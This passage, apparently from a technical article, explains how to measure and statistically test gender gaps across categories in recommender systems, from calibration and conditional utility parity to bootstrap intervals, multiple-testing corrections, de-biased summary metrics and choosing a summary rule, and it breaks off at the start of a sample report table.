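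Steck also acknowledges that plain calibration doesn't help people escape a filter bubble, since it never suggests a genre they haven't tried. He therefore proposes mixing the person's history with a broader target, such as equal shares for every genre. With four genres and a 20% weight on the broader target, someone who watched 70% romance and 30% action would get 61% romance, 29% action and 5% of each of the other two.

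The survey *Calibrated Recommendations* found 53 papers on calibration, almost all of which used film data. Only one reported a test on a live service. That test calibrated recommendations by item popularity instead of genre, and it promoted less popular items without reducing how often people clicked. The evidence that calibration improves people's experience is therefore limited, especially outside entertainment.

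### Taste or stereotype

If a recommender calibrates every list, differences between women's and men's histories carry over into their recommendations. The sample of MovieLens-1M that Taturyan and colleagues used shows how large these differences can be. These are the shares of the films each group wanted in the hidden part of the data:

| Genre | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 40% | 28% | +12 points |
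| Children's | 15% | 12% | +3 |
| Adventure | 8% | 11% | −3 |
| Crime | 12% | 15% | −3 |
| Horror | 11% | 15% | −4 |
| Science fiction | 14% | 19% | −5 |

The absolute differences add up to 30 points, so a recommender that gave each group exactly the mix it wanted would have a Gender Balance Score of 0.30. That is close to NeuMF's 0.31, the worst score in the earlier table. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because NeuMF's covers 18 genres and includes films with several labels. But a score of this size could come from differences in taste alone, so it isn't evidence of unfairness by itself.

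People who think recommendations should follow taste argue that a recommender exists to help people find what they want, and that giving women and men the same 34% share of romance would give the average woman too little and the average man too much. Taturyan and colleagues found that penalising coverage gaps during training halved women's utility for romance. Tsintzou and colleagues similarly consider gender differences natural in clothing recommendations.

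The best argument against calibration is that people's histories partly reflect what earlier systems showed them, as in the job board example. Calibration would treat women's few applications for managerial jobs as a preference and preserve that pattern. The survey of calibration itself warns that on job platforms calibration may reduce existing bias or maintain it. Kheya and colleagues also worry about individuals. In their example, the system may gradually stop showing action films to a woman who mainly watches dramas but also enjoys some action films, because it has learned that women don't watch them.

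That last worry supports calibration more than equal shares. A service could give women and men the same average share of action films while showing none to the women who like them. Calibration protects these women better because it matches recommendations to each user's history, and theirs includes action films. But it can't protect an interest a user has never had the chance to show.

Kheya and colleagues accept that tastes can differ by gender and don't insist on identical lists either. Their method has a setting that controls how strongly it pushes towards equal shares. They suggest prioritising fairness when recommending jobs and housing, and balancing it against personal preference when recommending films.

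This division is sensible, but past applications don't always show what people want. Suppose managerial jobs make up 10% of women's past applications and 30% of men's. Women may be less interested in these jobs, or they may be equally interested but have seen fewer of them, and the records could look the same either way. If the board gives everyone 20% and women really are less interested, they have to scroll past some jobs they don't want. But if they are equally interested and the board keeps them at 10%, some will miss jobs that could have changed their careers. The second mistake is much more harmful, so equal shares are the safer default for jobs. They are also the better standard for categories that nearly everyone would want more of, such as higher pay bands among jobs a person is qualified for.

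For films, matching each person's recent history is a better starting point, with some room for genres they haven't tried. Someone who sees too few thrillers can easily search for one, while ignoring people's tastes makes every list worse.

Neither standard justifies a recommender that makes the gap larger than it was in users' past choices. An evaluator can check for this by subtracting the gap in past choices from the gap in recommendations for each category. In the UserKNN test on MovieLens, the romance gap grew from 22 points to 28. Someone who trusts the history can defend the original 22 points as a difference in taste, but the recommender added the other 6.

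## Measuring how well each category serves the people who want it

Category coverage counts a managerial job in someone's list whether or not that person can use it. Suppose a woman and a man both want managerial work, and each is shown ten jobs, four of them managerial. The man would take any of his four, but three of the woman's are in cities she can't move to, and the fourth requires a licence she doesn't have. Coverage is 40% for both, so there is no category gap, even though the woman can't use any of the managerial jobs she was shown.

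Wang and colleagues decided against measures based only on what the recommender shows, because such measures don't account for what users prefer. A service could meet a target for horror films by showing them to people who dislike horror.

Evaluators can instead measure how well the recommender finds the items each person wants within each category. This would catch the woman's problem, but it requires knowing what people want, and records of their preferences can be wrong.

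### From exposure to utility in one category

Taturyan and colleagues calculate category utility by dividing the exposure of the items a user wants in that category by the most exposure any ranking could give to all the items the user wants. Some systems partly randomise the order, so the measure uses an item's *expected exposure*, its average exposure over all the rankings the system might show. In the earlier list of five, the first place gets 33.9% of the attention and the fourth gets 14.6%, so a job that comes first half the time and fourth the other half has an expected exposure of 24.3%.

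Suppose a woman wants only two jobs on the board. One is managerial and alternates between first and fourth place, and the other is administrative and always comes second. The best ranking would put them in the top two places, with a combined exposure of 55.3%. Dividing each job's average exposure by that maximum gives her a managerial utility of 24.3/55.3 = 0.44 and an administrative utility of 21.4/55.3 = 0.39, for a total of 0.83.

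Conditional utility parity holds if, in every category, the average of these figures is the same for women as for men. The evaluator has to exclude people with no recorded interests, because calculating their figures would mean dividing by zero.

### Averaging over everyone or only over interested users

Someone who wants no managerial jobs has a managerial utility of zero but still counts in these averages, which are the *all-user version* of the measure. Taturyan and colleagues also describe an alternative closer to equal opportunity, referred to here as the *interested-user version*. It averages only over people who want at least one item in the category, and it divides by the best exposure possible for the items they want in that category alone.

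The choice can decide whether there is a gap at all. Suppose 10% of women and 30% of men want only managerial jobs, and everyone else wants only administrative jobs. The board gives a utility of 0.5 to everyone who wants managerial jobs and 0.8 to everyone who wants administrative ones, regardless of gender:

| | Women | Men | Gap (women − men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managerial, all users | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
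| Administrative, all users | 0.72 | 0.56 | +0.16 |
| Total | 0.77 | 0.71 | +0.06 |
| Managerial, interested users | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Administrative, interested users | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Women's 0.05 is 10% × 0.5, since the other 90% contribute nothing. The all-user version measures how much women as a group benefit from managerial jobs, which depends on both how many of them want such jobs and how well the board serves them. The interested-user version measures how well the board serves the women who want managerial jobs. If the record of interests is accurate, the zeros in the last two rows better describe how this board treats women and men.

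The all-user version can also miss a difference in service. If the interested women got 0.6 and the interested men 0.2, women and men would each average 0.06 over all users. Conditional utility parity would hold for managerial jobs even though the board served interested women three times as well as interested men.

As in the earlier recall example, the interested-user version can show equality in every category even when the overall scores are unequal. In the table, neither category has a gap among interested users, but women's total is 0.06 higher than men's because more women want the category that the board handles well. An evaluator who uses this version therefore has to report the overall gap separately.

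Differences in what people want can still affect the interested-user version. Suppose a woman wants one managerial and one administrative job, a man wants only one managerial job, and the recommender is perfect. The man's job always comes first, so his managerial utility is 1. The woman's managerial job comes first half the time and second the other half, so her managerial utility averages (1 + 0.631)/2 = 0.82. The gap of 0.18 arises because her administrative job sometimes takes first place.

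### Parity as stability when the user mix changes

The share of women on a job platform may change, for example when it expands into a new sector or region. Let x be that share. The platform's average utility in a category is

x × women's utility + (1 − x) × men's utility = men's utility + x × (women's utility − men's utility)

This is a straight line in x whose slope is the category gap, so it is flat exactly when the gap is zero. Taturyan and colleagues therefore describe conditional utility parity as a kind of stability, because it holds exactly when every category's average utility stays the same whatever the share of women. Likewise, overall utility parity holds exactly when total utility stays the same whatever that share.

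On the board in the table, average managerial utility over all users is 0.15 − 0.10x, so it falls from 0.11 to 0.08 if the share of women rises from 40% to 70%. Everyone who wants a managerial job still gets 0.5, but someone who saw the average drop by more than a quarter might look for a fault in the ranker. Averaging only over people who want managerial jobs avoids this false alarm. The share of women in that group rises from 18% to 44%, but the average stays at 0.5. If interested women had been getting only 0.3, the average would have fallen from 0.46 to 0.41, reflecting a real difference in service.

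These predictions assume that the women who join are like the women already there. Suppose the platform has 60 men and 40 women, then expands into nursing and attracts 100 women who want only nursing jobs. Women now make up 70% of users, but average managerial utility over all users is (60 × 0.15 + 40 × 0.05)/200 = 0.055, not the predicted 0.08. Taturyan and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees cover changes in each group's share of users, not changes in how the group behaves. In practice, a group's share and behavior will often change together.

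The equivalence is simple algebra, so it adds no evidence about whether a gap is unfair. But it lets a company use the gap to plan for how much the quality of its recommendations will shift with its audience. It also covers several definitions of fairness. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) first worked it out for classifiers in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*. In their example, a program accepts 80% of one group and 40% of another. If the second group's share of the population is π, the overall acceptance rate is 0.8 − 0.4π, and the size of the slope, 0.4, is the demographic parity gap. For equal opportunity, they change the groups' shares only among the people who should be accepted.

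A flat line can also be a low one, since a board that serves women and men equally badly satisfies parity. To capture the level as well, Taturyan and colleagues set a target for each category and measure how far utility strays from it as the mix changes:

average squared distance from target = gap² × variance of x + (average utility − target)²

Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere from 10% to 90%, so its variance is 0.053. If the target is 0.12, the managerial line above scores about 0.0005 for its slope and 0.0004 for averaging 0.10 instead of 0.12. A board scores zero only if it meets the target for both women and men.

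### Comparing every cell with every other

The recall that Wang and colleagues calculate for each cell is also an interested-user measure, because it covers only users who want at least one item in the category. It ignores order within the top 20, so the woman who wants one managerial and one administrative job can score 1 for both. However, someone who wants 40 romances can't score more than 0.5, even with a perfect list.

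Wang and colleagues' criterion, *intersectional two-sided fairness*, requires the scores of any two cells to differ by no more than a small tolerance. Two genders and six genres make 12 cells and 66 pairs. Comparing women with men within each genre uses only six of those pairs. Wang and colleagues also compare across genres, for example women who want horror with both women and men who want crime films.

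In the MovieLens test, an ordinary matrix factorisation model had a recall of 0.398 for men who wanted crime films and 0.215 for women who wanted horror. Gender explains little of this 0.184 gap. Women who wanted crime films had a recall of 0.358, only 0.041 below men who wanted them. The remaining 0.143 is the gap between crime and horror among women.

Wang and colleagues also report the two kinds of difference separately. They use the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation of a set of scores divided by their mean. These are the results for the same model on three datasets, including Tenrec, which comes from a news service:

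| Dataset | User groups | Categories | Variation between user groups within a category | Variation between categories within a user group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | Gender | Film genres | 0.089 | 0.193 |
| Tenrec | Age | News channels | 0.045 | 0.119 |
| LastFM-2B | Gender | Music genres | 0.076 | 0.337 |

Recall varied more between categories than between user groups in all three datasets. This is partly because there were more categories than user groups, and four or six scores tend to spread out more than two or three. But that effect is too small to explain the fourfold difference on LastFM-2B. A recommender can therefore do badly on the full criterion mainly because it handles some categories better than others, even while treating women and men much the same within each category.

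The job board in the earlier table is such a case. It passes the interested-user comparison of women with men, but it would fail a comparison of all the cells because people who want managerial jobs get 0.5 and people who want administrative jobs get 0.8. This difference matters because it creates the overall gap of 0.06, since more women than men want administrative jobs. If the board raised managerial utility to 0.8, everyone would get 0.8, and differences in taste could no longer produce a gap. When people want several categories at once, equal cells make an overall gap less likely but don't rule it out.

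Some categories may be harder to predict than others. Requiring equal recommendation quality across categories could mean serving people worse in the easier ones, and Taturyan and colleagues deliberately don't require it. For a question about gender, it is usually enough to compare women with men within each category and then check the overall gap. Comparing every combination of gender and category makes more sense when the service also has obligations to providers in each category, or when people can't easily switch categories, since someone who needs managerial work doesn't benefit from excellent recommendations for administrative jobs.

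### When the record of what people want is biased

All these measures treat a click, a rating or an application as evidence that someone wanted an item, which is a loose standard. For example, Taturyan and colleagues count every MovieLens rating as an interest, so a film that someone gave one star counts as one they wanted.

Missing evidence is a bigger problem, because people can't click on what they never see. *Exposure bias* arises when a system's earlier recommendations affect what users do, and therefore what data it collects. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) warns that this bias can lead a recommender to neglect the special interests of some groups of users. Users' choices also depend on which items appear together. A woman may ignore a managerial job she would have liked because a better one appeared next to it, and the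 first job will then look unwanted in the data. *Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) also found in a simulation that recommendations can amplify exposure bias over time by changing users' profiles.

As in an earlier example, a biased record could hide unequal treatment within a category on the job board where 10% of women and 30% of men appear to want managerial jobs. Suppose 30% of women really want them, but both the earlier system and the new one show two-thirds of these women only administrative jobs. The interested-user score is still 0.5 for both groups because it leaves those women out. The gap between the all-user scores, 0.05 for women and 0.15 for men, looked like a harmless difference in taste but in this case reflects unequal treatment.

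If a category has a large gap between groups among all users but none among interested users, the evaluator should find out why fewer people in one group have a record of interest before attributing the gap to differences in taste.

Even among people with a recorded interest, the measured service can be wrong. Losing records at random does little harm to recall. If the data miss a random half of the managerial jobs that women want, the number found and the number wanted both fall by about half. But the losses are rarely random, because a new recommender tends to find the same kinds of jobs that the old one showed. Suppose a woman and a man each want ten managerial jobs:

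| | Jobs wanted | Wanted jobs on record | Jobs found by the new recommender | Measured recall | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Man | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

If all the jobs found are on record, the woman appears to get better service than the man, even though she actually gets a third as much.

Evaluators can partly correct for this by giving more weight to responses that were unlikely to be recorded. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) compares a recommendation to a drug that only some patients receive. The *propensity* is the probability that the data include a given user's response to a given item, and the evaluator weights each response by one divided by that probability. Suppose 100 women and 100 men would like a certain managerial job, and the old system showed it to 20 of the women and 60 of the men, chosen at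 random. Each woman's response gets a weight of 5 and each man's a weight of 1.67, so both groups count as 100 people. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) uses such weights to train and evaluate recommenders, and allows any suitable method for estimating the propensities.

The correction is only as reliable as those probabilities. If the old system never showed women a job, there are no responses to weight, and if it rarely did, a few women's responses can determine the result. Another measure in the survey, ATOP, assumes that all items a user would rate highly are equally likely to be missing from the data. That assumption fails on a job board where women saw fewer of the managerial jobs they would have liked.

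Asking people about randomly chosen items is more reliable. Petrov (2026), in *Algorithmc bias in Recommender Systems*, points out that researchers rarely test fairness methods on data collected this way, and so may misjudge how well the methods work. In Petrov's tests, some fairness methods benefited from this data and others didn't. The tests grouped users by how much popular content they consumed, not by gender, so they don't show how much gaps between women and men would change.

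A company can also measure recall with a random test like the one described earlier. It shows one randomly chosen managerial job to each of 2,000 women and 2,000 men, and keeps the cases where the person wants the job. It then checks whether the recommender would have put that job in the person's top 20. If 5% of each group want the job they see, each group has about 100 cases. If the recommender would have put the job in the top 20 in 30 of the women's cases and 50 of the men's, recall is about 0.30 for women and 0.50 for men. These estimates don't depend on which jobs the old system showed.

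## Testing, summarising and reporting the category gaps

In the random test of managerial jobs, the recommender would have found 30 of the 100 jobs that women wanted and 50 of the 100 that men wanted. A second test with different people would give different counts even if the recommender stayed the same. An evaluator therefore has to work out how large a gap chance alone could produce, which gets harder with more categories.

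### How much chance can move one gap

A *confidence interval* gives a range of plausible values for the true gap. If an evaluator repeated the study many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain it. For a difference between two proportions, *Beyond “Biased or Not”* (Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi, 2026) recommends Newcombe's hybrid score method, which works well even with small samples. For the managerial gap of −0.20, this method gives an interval from −0.33 to −0.06, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With the same recall but only 20 cases per group, the interval would run from −0.45 to +0.10, and the evaluator couldn't rule out equal service.

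Choi and colleagues study models that predict how students will do, but the same arithmetic applies to recommenders. They simulated a classifier with the same error rate for everyone, then compared a small group with the rest of 1,000 people. With ten people in the small group and a 10% error rate, the difference in false positive rates ranged from −0.115 to +0.188 in the middle 90% of runs. An evaluator who saw only one run could easily have concluded that the classifier was biased in either direction.

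The opposite mistake is to treat a gap that isn't statistically significant as proof of equal treatment. In a real dropout model, Choi and colleagues found a gap of 0.063 between female and male students, with an interval from −0.028 to 0.153. The data are compatible with no gap, but also with a gap of 15 percentage points. They prefer intervals to p-values because an interval shows how large the true gap might be. A *p-value* gives only the probability of getting a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no true gap.

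The evaluator can use the *bootstrap* for averages such as NDCG or category coverage, for which Newcombe's method doesn't work. The bootstrap imitates repeating the study by resampling the people in it. If the data include 273 women and 670 men, the evaluator draws 273 women and 670 men at random from those groups, allowing repeats, and recalculates every category gap. After repeating this several thousand times, the evaluator takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results for each gap.

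The resampling unit should be the whole user, not the individual recommendation. The 50 films in one woman's list all depend on the same viewing history, so they provide much less information than 50 films from 50 different women's lists. In the extreme case where each list contains only one genre, treating the films as independent would make the interval about seven times too narrow.

Choi and colleagues suggest bootstrapping when it isn't possible to collect more data, but resampling can't add information the sample lacks. If a cell has five women and none of them got a relevant item, every resample will also have a success rate of zero, so the bootstrap interval will run from zero to zero. Yet a true success rate of 40% would produce five failures out of five about 8% of the time.

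Resampling users also leaves out the randomness in training. Many recommenders start from random numbers, so training the same algorithm twice can produce different lists. To compare algorithms and not just two trained models, an evaluator should train each algorithm several times.

### Testing many categories at once

MovieLens has 18 genres. Suppose that none has a true gap and an evaluator tests each one at the 5% level. Each test then has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

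1 − 0.95¹⁸ = 0.60

Tests on genres aren't fully independent, since more romance in a list leaves less room for everything else, but the risk of false positives is still large. Search engine research has the same problem, because researchers often compare many systems at once. *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons* (2025) cites an estimate that 40% to 50% of uncorrected significance tests in that field are probably false positives.

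Several methods correct for this. Suppose the four smallest p-values among the 18 genres are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. Without a correction, the evaluator would report four gaps. The *Bonferroni* correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0028, so only the first gap passes. *Holm's* method uses the same threshold for the smallest p-value, then 0.05/17 for the next and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. It never finds fewer gaps than Bonferroni, though here it also finds only one. Both methods limit the chance of any false alarm to 5%.

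The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps it flags. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/18, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/18, and so on. It then finds the largest p-value that passes and flags that gap along with every gap that has a smaller p-value. Here it flags two. The method suits deciding which categories to investigate, because a false alarm leads only to some extra work. A public claim that a company treats women unfairly on managerial jobs needs the stricter standard.

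The bootstrap can also produce intervals that hold for all categories together. In each resample, the evaluator records how many standard errors each gap moved from its original value, and keeps the largest of the 18 movements. A *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. If 95% of these largest movements are below 3, intervals of 3 standard errors on either side of each gap should all be correct at once in about 95% of studies. An interval for a single category would need only 1.96 standard errors on either side. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) develops bounds of this kind for large numbers of subgroups. The bounds had to be adjusted for how noisy each group's estimate was, because otherwise they were useless for all but the largest groups.

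Testing categories one at a time can also miss a pattern across them. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examined which candidates recruiters contacted in 87 job categories. Women were over-represented in 13 of them, and the study counts the other 74 as favouring men. Men were over-represented even in childcare, where women supplied 63.7% of the CVs. Chance could explain the imbalance in some individual categories, but if there were no bias anywhere, about half of the categories should favour each gender, and the probability of 13 or fewer favouring women would be less than one in a billion. This calculation assumes the categories are independent, which isn't quite right if the same recruiters work in several of them, but the overall imbalance is too large to dismiss.

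### Why the Gender Balance Score is never zero

Kheya and colleagues treat Gender Balance Scores above zero as evidence that all five of their ordinary recommenders discriminate. But the score adds up absolute gaps, so random variation makes it positive even when there is no true gap.

It is possible to estimate how large this effect is. When there is no true gap, the average absolute value of a measured gap is about 0.8 times its standard error. MovieLens-100K has 273 women and 670 men. Suppose that a genre's share of the list typically varies between users by 2 percentage points. Then

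standard error of each gap = 0.02 × √(1/273 + 1/670) = 0.0014

expected score from chance alone = 18 × 0.8 × 0.0014 ≈ 0.021

On this dataset, VAE-CF scored 0.019, UserKNN 0.028 and MF 0.029. If users' lists varied by 3 points instead of 2, chance alone would give about 0.031, which is more than any of the three. Kheya and colleagues report no standard errors, so readers can't tell whether these models treated women and men differently. Chance is unlikely to explain NeuMF's score of 0.172, which is much larger. Most of the scores on MovieLens-1M are also well above the chance level. That dataset has over six times as many users, so with the same 2-point variation, chance would give only about 0.008.

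A simple way to check a real score is to shuffle the gender labels. The evaluator keeps every list as it is, randomly reassigns the labels "woman" and "man" in the same numbers, and recalculates the score. Repeating this a thousand times shows what scores to expect if gender were unrelated to the lists. If the true labels give a score higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, that is good evidence of a difference. This check doesn't require retraining the model, but it can't show whether the difference comes from taste or from stereotypes.

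An ordinary bootstrap interval around the Gender Balance Score cannot replace this check. Each resample also sums absolute gaps, so the interval will almost never include zero, even when the true score is zero.

### Removing the effect of chance from a summary

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this problem also affects summary rules other than totals of absolute gaps. Fairness researchers and software use these rules, often called meta-metrics, to turn many groups' results into one number. The rules they tested included the difference between the best and worst groups, the largest distance from the average, and the mean distance from the average. In simulations that split 5,000 people into 5 to 150 equal groups, every rule overestimated the true disparity, and the error grew as the groups got smaller.

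If a model's true performance varies equally by age and by language, but there are 15 age groups and 40 languages, the measured disparity will tend to be larger for language. A company might then spend its effort on the wrong problem, or accept a loss of accuracy to fix a disparity that doesn't exist.

The variance is the easiest summary to correct because there is an exact formula for the error:

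expected variance of measured scores = variance of true scores + average squared standard error

The evaluator can average the groups' estimated squared standard errors and subtract the result from the measured variance. If the difference is negative, evaluators conventionally report zero. The statistician William Cochran introduced this correction in 1954 for a different purpose.

Suppose a job board has five age groups, with 20 people in each who want managerial jobs. In these groups, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 people get at least one suitable job, so the success rates are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Their variance is 0.025. The squared standard error of a success rate p is p(1 − p)/20, which averages 0.0115 over the five groups. The corrected variance is 0.025 − 0.0115 = 0.0135, so nearly half of the apparent variation would be expected from chance alone.

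The corrected figure also needs an interval, but Lum and colleagues found that bootstrapping brings the problem back. The measured rates already contain one dose of chance, and resampling people adds another of about the same size. Their *double-corrected* estimator removes both by subtracting the average of

p(1 − p) × (2/n − 1/n²)

from the variance in each resample, where n is the group's size and p is now its success rate in the resample. The 1/n² term is there because resampling adds slightly less noise than the original sampling did.

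Suppose one resample gives 5, 9, 10, 13 and 15 successes. The variance of the rates is 0.037, and subtracting 0.0215 for noise leaves 0.0155. Subtracting the noise only once would have left 0.026, almost twice the estimate from the original data. The evaluator repeats this for several thousand resamples and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. With groups this small, the interval would include zero, so the board couldn't be confident that its service varied by age.

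Lum and colleagues tested how often such intervals contained the true variance, using 100 groups and 5,000 people:

| True performance | Group sizes | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal | Unequal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

A 95% interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time, so only the double-corrected version is usable. The other two methods gave a false positive every time there was no true disparity.

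The correction can also change the conclusion drawn from real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on the Adult dataset, a set of 1994 US census records, to predict who earned over $50,000. They then compared how often it correctly identified high earners in different racial and age groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear disparities by both race and age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The oldest age group made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people, and only some were high earners.

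This method needs a small change before it can summarise category gaps. The variance measures how much the gaps differ from one another, so it is zero if women get 0.10 less than men in every category. It is better to average the squared gaps, which measures their distance from zero. The same kind of correction applies:

corrected mean squared gap = average over categories of (gap² − squared standard error of the gap)

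This version also works better when people appear in several categories. Someone who wants both romances and horror films affects both gaps, so the errors in those gaps are correlated. The variance formula assumes independent groups, but the correction for a squared gap depends only on that gap's own standard error.

### Estimates for small cells

Correcting a summary doesn't make the estimates for individual cells more precise, and cells shrink quickly as attributes are combined. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with test data from 5,000 diabetes patients. Of these, 2,689 are female, 620 are female and over 80, and only 6 are female, over 80 and Hispanic. Evaluators often drop such small groups or merge them into an "other" category, and then can't detect harm to them.

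Small cells can also cause false alarms. *LiFT* (2020), which describes a fairness tool built at LinkedIn, reports that one model seemed unbiased in every country but one, where it appeared biased against people of unknown gender. Nearly everyone there was in the "unknown" group, leaving very few people recorded as male or female for comparison.

One response is to let small cells borrow information from the rest of the data. This is called *shrinkage*, because it pulls each cell's score towards an average. *MESD* (2026), which concerns whether a model's explanations are equally stable for different groups, uses a simple version:

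estimate = [n/(n + λ)] × cell's own score + [λ/(n + λ)] × average score

Here n is the number of people in the cell, and λ controls how strongly the estimate moves towards the average. Suppose λ is 20, the average recall is 0.40, and women's measured recall on horror films is 0.10. The estimate is 0.34 if the cell has only five women and 0.13 if it has 180, because the larger group provides much more evidence that the low score is real.

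Herlihy and colleagues use a more flexible method, a regression that can estimate separate effects for being a woman, for being over 80, and for each combination of such traits. A penalty keeps these effects small unless the data support larger ones. In their tests, the estimates were considerably more accurate than scores calculated separately for each group, especially for small groups. *SureMap* (2024) can also use information from other evaluations, such as tests of the same kind of model by several clients. Even one additional evaluation improved accuracy.

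Recommender researchers have used the same idea for individual readers. A person who has rated three books, all by women, doesn't necessarily read only women. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* describes how Ekstrand and Kluver used a statistical model to smooth each reader's apparent preference according to how active the reader was.

However, shrinkage can obscure the disparities the evaluator is looking for, because it pulls unusually bad scores for a combination of group and category towards the average. If the five women's true recall is 0.10, the estimate of 0.34 hides a serious problem. Shrunken estimates are useful for predicting how a cell will score next time, but the report should also include the raw score and its interval.

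### How the summary rule can change the ranking

Even with perfect data, evaluators would have to decide what to do with many gaps. Suppose a company is choosing between two job recommenders, A and B, and knows the true recall for women and men who want each kind of job:

| Category | A: women | A: men | A: gap | B: women | B: men | B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managerial | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.45 | 0.65 | −0.20 |
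| Administrative | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Care | 0.55 | 0.45 | +0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Construction | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Sales | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The fairer system depends on the rule:

| Summary rule | A | B | Fairer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean of the gaps | 0.00 | −0.04 | A |
| Mean absolute gap | 0.08 | 0.04 | B |
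| Largest absolute gap | 0.10 | 0.20 | A |
| Variance of the gaps | 0.010 | 0.008 | B |
| Recall in the worst-served cell | 0.40 | 0.45 | B |

System A has moderate gaps in four categories, while B has one large gap. The signed mean is the weakest of these rules because it lets A's gaps cancel out. The other rules reflect disagreements about what matters. The mean squared gap is 0.008 for both systems, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

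The largest gap and the worst-served cell rank A and B differently. Women looking for managerial jobs get better service from B than from A, but men gain even more, so the gap is wider under B. Someone who cares about equality may prefer A, while someone who cares most about the worst-served people should prefer B.

*Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) studies such conflicts systematically. It treats building a summary as three choices: whether to compare each group with every other group or with the average, whether to give some gaps more weight, and how to combine the results. It points out that most researchers use the largest gap without explaining why.

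One test used several made-up sets of scores for four groups. In every unequal set, the lowest score was 0.1 and the highest was 0.9, so the largest gap was always 0.8, whether one group was far behind three equal ones, the groups formed two separate blocks, or the scores rose gradually. Four other rules each gave a different ranking of the sets.

Monnier and colleagues found similar conflicts when comparing real models. They trained seven models on the Adult dataset and compared how well each identified high earners in ten groups defined by sex and race. Every model was the fairest according to at least one rule. For example, the largest gap for one model, a support vector machine, was smaller than for any other, but that model also had the most gaps above a threshold.

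Some of these reversals may be noise, since Lum and colleagues found that the apparent racial disparities in the same measure on this dataset could be due to chance. But the made-up scores have no sampling error, so better data wouldn't remove the underlying disagreement.

The choice of rule tends to matter more as the number of groups grows. Monnier and colleagues generated 1,000 random sets of scores and ranked them by fairness under different rules. With four groups, two rules agreed on which of two sets was fairer in about 87% to 94% of cases, depending on which rules were compared. With eight groups, agreement fell to between 75% and 90%. Real systems don't produce random scores, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the choice of rule could affect the result of an evaluation of 18 genres.

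Even with a single rule, changing the settings can reverse which recommender looks fairer. In the example of the two job recommenders, 80% of A's categories and 20% of B's have gaps larger than 0.05, so B looks fairer. With a threshold of 0.15, the figures are 0% for A and 20% for B, so A looks fairer.

Researchers also disagree about whether to weight groups by size. Giving larger groups more weight reduces the effect of noisy estimates, but Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues object in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) that it lowers the standard for minorities. They criticise the rule that Kearns and colleagues use, which multiplies each group's difference from the average by its share of the data. If a model is right 85% of the time overall but only 15% of the time for a group with 1% of the data, the weighted difference is 0.007. If collecting more data raises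 the group's share to 20%, the weighted difference becomes 0.14 even though the model treats the group no worse, so a company could look fairer by collecting less data about the group.

Monnier and colleagues recommend choosing a rule based on which pattern of gaps would do the most harm. The largest gap is a reasonable choice for a job board, where people can't easily switch categories. The mean absolute gap may be more informative for films, where they can. The company should choose the rule before it sees the results, because if each of seven models can be the fairest under some rule, a company that chooses afterwards can make almost any model look good.

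### The SM-GBiasedMF result

The comparison of SM-GBiasedMF with the matrix factorisation model that Kheya and colleagues trained for fairness shows how these problems combine. SM-GBiasedMF had a slightly better total on MovieLens-100K, 0.0053 against 0.0060, but still had clear gaps on romance and science fiction. These totals use the CMRR version of the Gender Balance Score, one of six versions that Kheya and colleagues calculated.

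The largest gap would have been a better summary for anyone worried about stereotyped genres. Kheya and colleagues conclude that evaluators should look at each category as well as the total.

Their conclusion is right, but the ranking that prompted it is weak evidence about the two models. The scores differ by only 0.0007, or about 0.00004 per genre, and there are no standard errors. Ordinary matrix factorisation scored 0.0055 on the same measure, so if these differences were meaningful, training for fairness would have made the model less fair. The fairness-trained model beat SM-GBiasedMF on the other five versions of the score, with 0.023 against 0.038 for coverage, for example.

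The same caution applies to the romance and science fiction gaps. Kheya and colleagues call the bias significant but report no test, and they chart only four of the 18 genres, chosen for being stereotypical. A table of all 18 gaps with intervals would have shown whether either model was really fairer, and on which genres.

### A model report

For each category, a useful report gives the signed gap between the groups, each group's score and the number of cases. Readers can then see which group is worse off, whether the service is good or bad for both, and how much evidence there is.

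This is how a job board might report random tests of five job categories. Before the tests, it adopted the following rule:

- It raises a concern if the interval excludes zero and the gap is at least 0.10 in either direction.
- It raises no concern if the whole interval lies between −0.10 and +0.10.
- In all other cases, it collects more data.

The board uses 99% intervals because there are five comparisons, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to about 5%. The number of cases is in brackets:

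| Category | Women's recall | Men's recall | Gap (women − men) | 99% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
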